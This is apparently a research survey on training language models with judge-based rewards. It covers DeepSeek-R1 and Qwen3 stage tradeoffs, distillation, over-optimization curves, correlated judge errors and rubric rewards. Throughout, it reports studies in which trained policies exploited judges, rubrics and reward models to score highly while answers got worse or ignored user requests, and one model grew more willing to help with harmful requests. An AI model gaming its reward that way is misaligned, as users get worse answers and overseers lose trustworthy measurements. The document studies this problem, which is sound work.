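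Some preference for headings and lists is reasonable if they make an answer easier to read. Soumik therefore had two people compare 30 of the pairs. The two people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With so few pairs, 73% is not clearly different from the human rate, but 97% is.

GPT-4o was also among the judges whose style scores matched their overall scores almost perfectly in 2024. If formatting barely affected its judgments when the content was the same, it is very unlikely to have based its 2024 verdicts on formatting. This is another reason to suspect that the 2024 style scores reflected a general impression, although the two experiments may have used different versions of GPT-4o.

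The evidence on length is mixed. Soumik's judges compared answers with padded versions nearly three times as long. Llama and both Gemini models tended to prefer the padded versions, with bias scores from 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges across 541,000 judgments and found a length bias below 0.011 for every judge. The two measures probably differ, since that paper compares its figure with earlier estimates of the share of score variation explained by length. Ordinary differences in length can have little effect on a judge's scores even when the judge prefers deliberately padded answers.

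One possible fix is to tell the judge to put accuracy first. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) tested this with GPT-4.1 as the judge on 500 Arena-Hard prompts, keeping the two competing models' answers fixed. The total score changed by half a point, which was within the margin of error. GPT-4.1 may already have given accuracy enough weight, or the new instructions may have had little effect on how it judged. Yorke compared only one pair of models, and neither had been trained to please a judge, so the experiment is not a strong test of whether such instructions would lower the score of a stylish but inaccurate model.

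Yorke's control run is more informative for anyone using judges to label training data. Between runs with the same instructions, the outcome (win, loss or tie) changed on 21.2% of prompts, but the total score moved by only about a point because the changes mostly cancelled out. With accuracy-first instructions, 26.9% of outcomes differed from the default, so the judge's usual inconsistency accounts for most of those differences.

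*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares models of similar ability. Ten AI agents each trained the same NVIDIA base model into an assistant, and people then compared the assistants without knowing which was which. The human ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on WildBench, a judge-scored chat test, but did not track scores in competition mathematics. The model with the best score on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, came eighth in the human ratings. The mathematics result is imprecise because AIME has only 30 problems and there were only ten models, but the pattern matches the 2024 leaderboards, where judge scores were also closer to human ratings than answer-key scores were.

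Part of that agreement may come from a shared preference for longer answers, since the longer answer won 72% of the human votes that had a winner. Huang and colleagues then gave each agent the votes on its own model and three more days of training. Human ratings, measured against NVIDIA's own assistant and adjusted for style, improved for eight of the ten models. Benchmark scores changed little, and those changes had no clear relationship to the changes in ratings.

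One model, trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash, had a large benchmark loss in this second round. It fell 18 points on a scale where 0 is the base model and 100 is NVIDIA's assistant. Most of the drop was a measurement artifact, because many of its answers no longer ended in a form that the scoring programs could read. But the model also became more willing to help with harmful requests. Its score for this on StrongREJECT, which a language model grades, rose from 2.6 to 24.5, and misread final answers would not explain that increase.

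## DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3: the conflict inside large reasoning models

DeepSeek and Alibaba both reported that chat training conflicted with problem-solving in reasoning models they released in 2025. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and it learns this mostly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Developers then usually add rewards for good answers to ordinary requests, which can lower performance in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek saw programming performance fall while its helpfulness reward rose, and kept the training with that reward short. Alibaba's Qwen team measured small losses in mathematics and programming and accepted them in exchange for a more versatile model.

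### How DeepSeek combined rules with a reward model

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models built on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1-Zero learned only from rule-based rewards for correct answers, working code, and marking off its reasoning in the required format. The researchers did not use a neural reward model for these problems because they had found that models learn to exploit one in large-scale training. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, the more general assistant, the researchers added rewards for helpfulness and safety.

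The helpfulness reward came from AI feedback. DeepSeek-V3 compared pairs of answers to non-reasoning questions, judging each pair four times with the answers in random order. The researchers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear average preference, made sure preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall, and trained a reward model on them. The reward model scored only the final summary that follows the chain of thought, so that the reward would interfere less with the reasoning.

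DeepSeek-V3 made these comparisons using the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, which uses a different model as its judge. Some of R1's later gain on Arena-Hard may therefore come from training on the test's grading criteria.

Both kinds of reward enter training through an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, 16 in this case, and each answer's reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage:

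$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers to a mathematics problem are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the reward model instead scores 16 answers to a request for travel advice, giving 4 of them 3.1 and the other 12 3.0, the advantages are the same. A difference of 0.1 points has the same effect as the difference between right and wrong, unless other rewards add to the spread.

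The formula also treats the two rewards differently late in training. Once all 16 answers to a mathematics problem are correct, their rewards are equal and the problem no longer changes the model being trained. A reward model rarely gives 16 answers the same score, so its scores keep changing the model being trained, even when the differences between them reflect only the reward model's biases.

R1's last stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used general prompts and preference rewards only in the final 400, because it had found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking, its term for judge exploitation. If each step used 32 prompts, as in the earlier stage, these 400 steps covered at most 12,800 prompts, including reasoning problems.

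### The reward rose while Codeforces performance fell

A plot in the appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* is the evidence for this limit. During a run with the helpfulness reward model, the reward trended upward while performance declined on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site where a solution counts only if it passes the tests. *DeepSeek-R1* presents the decline as an effect of reward hacking on complex reasoning.

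The plot shows a conflict between the reward and programming performance, but it is weaker evidence that the model exploited the reward. The reward model was trained on non-reasoning questions, so a fall on Codeforces does not show that the chat answers were worse than their scores implied. The answers may have become more helpful while the model lost some programming ability, which would be a real tradeoff. Human ratings of chat answers from several points in the run could distinguish exploitation from a tradeoff, but the researchers did not report any.

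They also don't say whether the model was still earning rule-based rewards for programming in this run. If it was, those rewards were too weak to prevent the decline. If it wasn't, the model may have lost a skill it was no longer being trained on. They don't break down the failed solutions either, so a change in output format remains a possible explanation.

The researchers also found a smaller loss from a reward that used no judge. To stop the model from mixing languages, they rewarded it for the proportion of words in its chain of thought that were in the target language. When they tested this reward on a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, its programming score fell slightly and its mathematics score held steady. They kept the reward because readers prefer the result. A program can count words without error, so the loss came from the goal itself rather than from how the researchers measured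 it.

### Scores at each stage of R1

The researchers tested three intermediate models, Dev1 to Dev3, as well as R1-Zero and R1.

| Model | Latest training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Rule-based rewards only | 24.7 | 53.6 | 77.9 | 1444 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | 50.1 | 77.0 | 59.0 | 1534 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 55.8 | 73.2 | 74.0 | 1687 |
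| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 62.1 | 75.6 | 78.1 | 1746 |
| R1 | Rule-based rewards, then both kinds | 87.6 | 92.3 | 79.8 | 2029 |

Dev1's AlpacaEval 2 win rate was double R1-Zero's, but its AIME accuracy was 19 points lower. The lower AIME score reflects missing training, and no preference reward was involved. DeepSeek made Dev1 by fine-tuning the base model, rather than R1-Zero, on examples of readable reasoning, so Dev1 had not had R1-Zero's 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning.

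In the final stage, scores rose on both judge-scored and objectively graded tasks. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose by 25.5 points and the Arena-Hard score by 16.7. The Codeforces rating rose by 283 and AIME accuracy by 1.7 points, equivalent to half a problem out of 30. The released model therefore does not show the conflict that appeared in the appendix run.

The preference rewards may still have done harm. The first 1,300 steps of the stage trained only on reasoning and could have raised the Codeforces rating above 2029 before the last 400, which added the preference rewards, brought it down. The researchers did not publish scores from the point where the preference rewards began, so readers cannot separate the effects of the two parts. For the same reason, the 25.5-point gain in win rate cannot all be credited to the helpfulness reward.

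R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on two other tests, with 71.5% against 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 78.8% against 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad. Dev2 scored even lower than R1 on both before any preference reward was used, so that reward cannot have caused the original gap. One possible cause is the fine-tuning on readable reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond the human style they trained into R1.

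To limit length bias, the researchers showed the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard judges only R1's final summary, not its long chain of thought. A summary can still win through its formatting or tone. R1 led OpenAI's o1-mini by only 0.3 points on Arena-Hard but by 29.8 on AlpacaEval 2, so its 87.6% win rate on AlpacaEval 2 partly reflects something specific to that test.

Human votes suggest that much of the chat quality was real. A week after its release, R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena with o1 and a Gemini model, in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. The researchers did not submit the intermediate models, so the votes can't show how much the last stage contributed.

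### Qwen3-32B: small losses over two stages

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a more useful breakdown by training stage, because each stage started from the model produced by the one before. The Qwen team first fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on examples of worked reasoning, then trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Two more stages turned this specialized model into a general assistant.

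One of these stages merged two modes into the same model, a thinking mode that writes a chain of thought and a non-thinking mode that answers directly. The team used supervised fine-tuning on a mix of examples from both. To protect the reasoning, they had the model from the previous stage write the thinking examples and kept only those that passed a filter. This stage had no preference reward, though the team used automatically generated checklists to assess the non-thinking examples.

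The last stage, general reinforcement learning, covered more than 20 tasks and used three kinds of reward. Rule-based rewards checked things such as formatting and instruction following. For some tasks, another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, graded answers against a reference answer. For open-ended requests, a reward model trained on human preferences scored answers without a reference.

| Test | Thinking: after reasoning training | Thinking: after merging | Thinking: after general training | Non-thinking: after merging | Non-thinking: after general training |
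|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 92.8 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| MMLU-Redux | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 85.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 50.4 | 54.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 31.3 |

In thinking mode, the Arena-Hard score rose by 7.0 points over the two stages, while accuracy fell by 2.4 points on AIME and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems. The team suggests that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialized ability on hard problems, and says it chose to accept this for overall versatility.

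Most of the AIME loss came before general reinforcement learning began. Merging the modes accounts for 1.9 of the 2.4 points lost on AIME and 1.2 of the 2.7 points lost on LiveCodeBench, but it also raised Arena-Hard by 2.6 points. Judged scores can therefore rise while accuracy falls, even when training uses no reward from a judge.

In the last stage, scores fell another 0.5 points on AIME and 1.5 on LiveCodeBench. The preference reward may have caused some of this, but so may the other rewards, which trained the model to use tools, control its format and answer from documents. Some rewards may also have raised the scores, hiding part of the harm done by others. Rerunning the stage without the preference reward would help separate these effects, but the team did not report such a run.

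These losses are also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Each AIME score is the average of 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, and random variation between attempts gives the difference between two scores a standard error of up to about 1.2 points. The last stage's 0.5-point loss is well within that range, and even the total 2.4-point loss is less than one problem out of 30. The team doesn't list the number of attempts for LiveCodeBench, but the score there fell consistently across both stages.

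The non-thinking results make a general loss of mathematical knowledge unlikely. The last stage raised the model's non-thinking accuracy by 2.5 points on AIME and 4.2 on GPQA, while its thinking scores slipped. If the thinking-mode loss is real, it probably comes from a change in how the model carries out a long chain of thought. For example, the model might stop too early or check its work less often. The "Qwen3 Technical Report" shows that accuracy rises with the length allowed for thinking, but does not report how the length of the model's thinking changed between stages.

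The table also shows that Arena-Hard scores depend little on difficult reasoning at this level. With thinking turned off, the final model's Arena-Hard score fell only from 93.8 to 92.8, while its AIME accuracy fell from 81.4% to 31.0%. A developer who tracked only the judged score could miss a severe loss in mathematics, and could even more easily miss a loss of two points.

DeepSeek kept rule-based rewards for mathematics and programming through R1's last training stage, and both scores rose. The Qwen team's description of Qwen3's final stage lists instruction-following, formatting, preferences, tool use and specialized scenarios, but not competition mathematics or programming. Scores for the rewarded skills rose, while those for competition problems slipped. This suggests that a model is less likely to lose a skill if it keeps practising it with checkable rewards, although the two models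 differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison.

### Losses between stages in 2026 reports

Several technical reports from 2026 describe similar conflicts, usually as a problem of training a model for one skill after another. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Z.ai, warns that successive stages of reinforcement learning can cumulatively degrade what the model learned earlier.

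NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) gives the most specific account. It describes training a 30-billion-parameter model in stages and reports which stages interfered with each other. Training the model to follow checkable instructions, such as a word limit, could lower its Arena-Hard score, the reverse of the usual pattern. Training it on preferences could weaken instruction-following. Some training with verifiable rewards shortened the model's reasoning, which could hurt its mathematics.

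The order of training and the mode used for preference training affected how much was lost. NVIDIA's researchers put instruction training first so that later preference training could repair the damage to chat quality. They ran preference training only in thinking mode. Using both modes gave slightly better results on some tests but weakened instruction-following so much that the model could not fully recover its earlier gains.

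Like DeepSeek, NVIDIA kept preference training short, at about 30 steps. It also used a penalty for moving away from the starting model, though it had set that penalty to zero in the instruction-following and multi-domain stages. NVIDIA reports that performance in other domains held up.

### Distillation from several teachers

The remedy that these developers share is on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher's probabilities for each token. In the version used by NVIDIA, the advantage of the token $y_t$ is

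$$a_t = \log \pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t\mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt and the answer so far, and $\pi_\theta$ is the student. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the advantage is 1.10, and the student learns to use that token more. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student 0.4, the advantage is −1.39. With several teachers, the developer can use a mathematics specialist for mathematics prompts and a chat specialist for chat prompts.

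This gives the student feedback on every token, whereas GRPO typically gives one reward for the whole answer. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* had already shown the benefit for smaller models. An 8-billion-parameter model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 reached 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, or 74.4% after 1,800 GPU hours of distillation instead.

NVIDIA used three earlier checkpoints of the model as teachers. The mathematics teacher was the checkpoint from before any reinforcement learning, which was already strong at mathematical reasoning. The second had been through preference training, and the third came from the instruction-following and multi-domain stages. After 52 steps of distillation, the student's score on Arena-Hard's hard prompts rose from 71.5 to 85.5. Preference training alone reached 81.7 after 100 steps and 80.7 after 160. In a separate run on mathematics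 only, distillation raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 89.9% to 92.0%, matching the teacher.

Xiaomi's results were similar. Distillation raised MiMo-V2-Flash from 89.3% to 94.1% on the 2025 AIME and from 77.5% to 83.2% on LiveCodeBench, slightly above the specialist teachers in both cases. Z.ai uses distillation as the final stage of GLM-5, with models from earlier stages as teachers. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek entirely replaced its stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks with distillation from more than ten specialists, partly to avoid the losses that mixed training often causes. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that developers still have to decide which teacher applies to a prompt and what to do when teachers' behaviours conflict.

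*MOPD* (2026) found that the choice of teacher greatly affected distillation into a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. With a mathematics teacher from the same training pipeline, the student scored 65.3% on the 2026 AIME. Replacing that teacher with a stronger but less similar Qwen3 model lowered the score to 51.6%. The same replacement lowered it to 0.4% in another version of the method, which compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for several likely tokens at each step. Instruction-following barely changed in the first version, so the damage was mostly limited to mathematics.

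Distillation may also preserve individual skills better than it combines them. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) tested this with two invented operations, A and B. A student learned from two specialists, each trained on one operation. On problems that required both operations, which the training excluded, the student averaged 78% when the operations came in one order and 74% in the other. A model trained on both operations at once by reinforcement learning reached 93% and 90%. In a separate experiment, students of mathematics specialists did worse than the original base model on most programming tests, so distillation did not prevent losses outside the subjects taught.

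Distillation addresses tradeoffs between skills but not judge exploitation. A student copies whatever its chat teacher learned from a reward model, including features that the reward model overvalues. NVIDIA's student scored higher on Arena-Hard than the model trained directly on preferences, but a judge also scores Arena-Hard. The higher score could reflect better answers, more efficient copying of features that judges reward, or both.

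DeepSeek has also changed its chat reward. *DeepSeek-V4* replaces reward models that output a single score with the model in training, which judges answers by reasoning through written criteria. Reinforcement learning improves its judging with a small amount of human annotation. The researchers describe the resulting scores as highly robust. Written criteria should leave less room for vague preferences, but the model is still grading itself, as in the self-rewarding experiments.

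The other approach is to depend less on judges. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses a standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, with no new algorithm, and attributes essentially all of its gains to larger, more varied and more verifiable training tasks and environments. This extends checkable rewards to more kinds of work, but creative writing and personal advice still have no reference answers to check against.

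## Reinforcement learning with a language model as judge

DeepSeek added preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's training because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. In a common form of this problem, called over-optimization, a model trains against an imperfect score, and its true quality rises and then falls while the score keeps rising. Developers can watch for this by having a second judge score the answers, but experiments from 2026 show that a model can learn to exploit both judges at once.

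### The over-optimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without paying for human labels. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues used most of these to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy by reinforcement learning. The gain in gold score followed the curve

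$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy (the model that reinforcement learning trains), $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ is its starting point, and $d$ measures how far apart they are. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimization counteracts the rise. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$.

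With made-up values of $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the gold score has risen by 0.57 at a distance of 3. The gain peaks at 0.74 at a distance of 7.4, then falls to 0.44 at 15, and at 20 the policy is no better than when it started. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to $d$ throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see no reason to stop training.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and almost the same $\alpha$. In the example, lowering $\beta$ to 0.08 moves the peak from a distance of 7.4 to 15.6 and raises the peak gold score from 0.74 to 1.25. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping early would, but did not raise the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

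They attribute the eventual fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Random errors in the proxy would make the gold score rise less than the proxy score, but would not make it fall. But a proxy that has learned to prefer longer answers may keep rewarding extra length after it stops being useful.

The curve also fits DPO and similar methods, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4 win rates in place of a gold score. But the curve describes only one measure of quality at a time. In the SimPO learning-rate experiment, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was still rising when GSM8K accuracy dropped by 20 points, so a model can lose mathematical ability before its chat score peaks.

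Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far training can safely go with a given amount of preference data. In their theory, the best possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence from the starting model. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$. This doubles the divergence that the data can support, but it raises the best possible gain by only 41%. The formula fitted their experiments well, although these selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of using reinforcement learning.

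### Judges with and without reasoning

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with language models as judges. The reference judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded them for matching its score.

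The smaller judges then supplied the reward for training three policies (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct) for up to 1,200 steps. Liu and colleagues tracked scores from the training judge and the reference judge on 1,000 held-out prompts.

With non-reasoning judges, most policies reached the maximum training score of 9, but their reference scores eventually fell. Reference scores peaked higher and fell later with larger judges, but they still fell with the 14-billion-parameter judge. Liu and colleagues tried a KL penalty at four strengths with that judge, and none prevented the fall.

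With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

The table shows how closely each judge agrees with the reference judge on a fixed set of answers. A score of 100 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level expected by chance.

| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' reference score late in training |
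|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | High |

The reference judge wrote the rubrics, which were lists of criteria for each prompt. With them, the 14-billion-parameter judge had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies trained with it still ended with low reference scores. A judge's accuracy on existing answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward, because training produces new kinds of answers.

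Liu and colleagues also tested the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge on the second version of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as judge. It scored 89.6% on the creative-writing prompts, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 92.4% for OpenAI's o3, but 39.1% on the hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on the creative-writing prompts and 86.2% on the hard prompts, almost matching o3 on both. These scores include Arena-Hard's style adjustment, which did not remove the advantage.

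When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to get high scores from the judges without doing what users had asked. The judges' instructions already called for giving such answers a very low score, and several revisions of the reference judge's prompt did not solve the problem.

The high scores therefore came from exploiting the judge. Liu and colleagues did not run any tests with answer keys, so the experiment does not show whether the policies also lost knowledge or mathematical ability. The exploitation worked less well for policies that started from Qwen models, which did not score as high on Arena-Hard.

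### Why two judges can be wrong together

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. Leaving out the noise and splitting the bias into a part that two judges share and a part specific to each gives

$$J_1 = q + s + b_1, \qquad J_2 = q + s + b_2$$

where $q$ is quality, $s$ is the shared bias, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the separate biases. If training against the first judge mainly increases $b_1$, its score rises while the second judge's score stays flat or falls. This matches what happened with the non-reasoning judges. If training increases $s$, both scores rise even if quality drops, as seems to have happened with the reasoning judges.

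It is still a useful warning when one judge's score rises while another's falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a constant bias cannot cause this, because it only shifts a judge's whole curve up or down. But when both scores rise, that does not show that the answers have improved.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, some of the shared bias may have come from training. The successful reasoning judges had imitated the reference judge's reasoning and may have copied its weaknesses along with its standards. Similar judges without that step did not produce high scores from the reference judge. Copying would not explain the high scores that GPT-4.1 gave, because it played no part in the training.

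Judges often make the same mistakes even without such a connection. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation $\bar\rho$ between judges' errors on pairs of answers with trusted labels. They then estimated how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information as a panel of $n$:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

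The main panel used five open-weight models with two judging prompts each, making ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, even though they came from different companies.

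Incorrect labels could explain part of the higher figure, since accurate judges would all disagree with a wrong label and appear to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation in the ten-judge panel. The effect could be larger for judges that make few real errors.

Other studies also suggest that judges' errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel is worth 2.0 to 2.4 independent votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of judge. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given.

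Adding a different kind of judge can make a panel more independent but less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker open-weight ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three accurate judges. All of these studies used existing answers rather than answers from a policy trained against the judges.

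### Rubric-based rewards

Many developers now use rubrics to break the judge's task into smaller questions. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a formula turns the decisions into a reward. The criteria make the reward easier to inspect, but a policy can exploit the judge's mistakes or gaps in the rubric.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these two problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120b as the judge, and checked the results with a panel of three stronger models. In medicine, the share of criteria newly marked as met by GPT-4o-mini that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65%. The better judge, gpt-oss-120b, left much less to exploit, and its share stayed between 15%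 and 21%.

Using a better judge did not correct the flaws in the rubrics, however. A panel compared the model's medical answers from before and after training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. It rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less factually correct and much less concise.

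About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and under 9% was on checking correctness or avoiding faults. This is understandable, since listing the facts a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. However, the drop in factual correctness was measured with judges' ratings rather than an answer-key test.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) investigates the formula that combines the criteria. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

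$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight. Suppose a medical rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is telling the user to call an ambulance. An answer that meets this criterion and four others scores 0.5. An answer that never mentions an ambulance but meets seven others scores 0.7, so training favours the second answer.

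The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with this reward and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics. Its score on the detailed criteria for each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its "appropriateness" score, which measures whether the answer made the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. This second score used separate criteria that were written by physicians and held out from training. The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, assigned both scores, so the difference came from the criteria.

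Answers were about four times as long after training, but length does not seem to fully explain the low appropriateness score. A run with half the response limit produced answers 42% shorter and still scored only 27.1. Grouping the same criteria and giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group raised appropriateness to 34.9. The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8, still well below the untrained model, because an answer can make up for failing one group by satisfying another.

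### Rubric training and answer-key scores

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also reports answer-key results, averaged over three training runs. MedQA contains medical exam questions, and ResearchQA is a judge-scored test of answers to research questions. The medical and science scores come from separate policies, each trained on its own subject. In the table, "Rubric RL" is reinforcement learning with the usual weighted reward. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example answers supplied with the rubric dataset for medicine and is included as a comparison without a judge's reward.

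| Model | HealthBench | MedQA | ResearchQA | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.1 | 65.2 | 51.8 | 41.1 |
| Rubric RL | 31.9 | 62.6 | 62.9 | 44.7 |
| ProRubric | 34.7 | 65.1 | 61.1 | 43.9 |
| SFT | 35.1 | 59.5 | 63.2 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.4 | 69.0 | 55.9 | 42.9 |
| Rubric RL | 36.4 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 49.8 |
| ProRubric | 39.9 | 69.9 | 64.9 | 50.0 |
| SFT | 40.4 | 67.8 | 67.4 | 31.0 |

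With rubric RL, the smaller medical policy gained 5.8 points on HealthBench and lost 2.6 on MedQA. The larger one gained a similar amount on HealthBench and lost almost nothing on MedQA. In science, judged and answer-key scores rose at both sizes. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the smaller policy's gain there is about seven questions. The researchers also caution that scores on individual tests varied considerably between runs. The results don't show a consistent tradeoff between rubric rewards and answer-key accuracy.

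The medical result also shows that a policy can keep its medical knowledge and still become less useful, a loss that answer-key tests can miss. Appropriateness fell by more than half in the smaller policy, while MedQA accuracy fell by less than three points. MedQA tests whether a model can choose the right option, so it doesn't measure whether a worried parent can find the important advice in a 10,000-character answer.

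The SFT models lost more than the rubric-trained ones on every answer-key comparison in the table, including about 12 points on GPQA for the larger model, but their judged scores still rose. As in Qwen3's merging stage, imitation produced this pattern without any reward from a judge.

Two judges that were not given the rubrics disagreed about whether the science answers had improved. In blind comparisons of the smaller policy with its starting model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the starting model in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. The GPQA gain suggests that the policy had not lost its scientific knowledge, but it does not show which judge was right about the written answers.

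Other papers report gains on both judge-scored and objectively graded tests. The rubric-trained model in *ARES* (2026) scored highest of the methods compared on all three mathematics and coding tests, but not on MMLU-Pro. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with a trained judge improved knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Empty or unfinished outputs also became less common on most of its tests, so some of the gain may come from the model giving more answers that a program could score.

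That judge had no access to the model's hidden reasoning. When the developers rewarded the shortest reasoning, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the model's score from the judge improved. They recommend penalizing length only when it falls outside an acceptable range.

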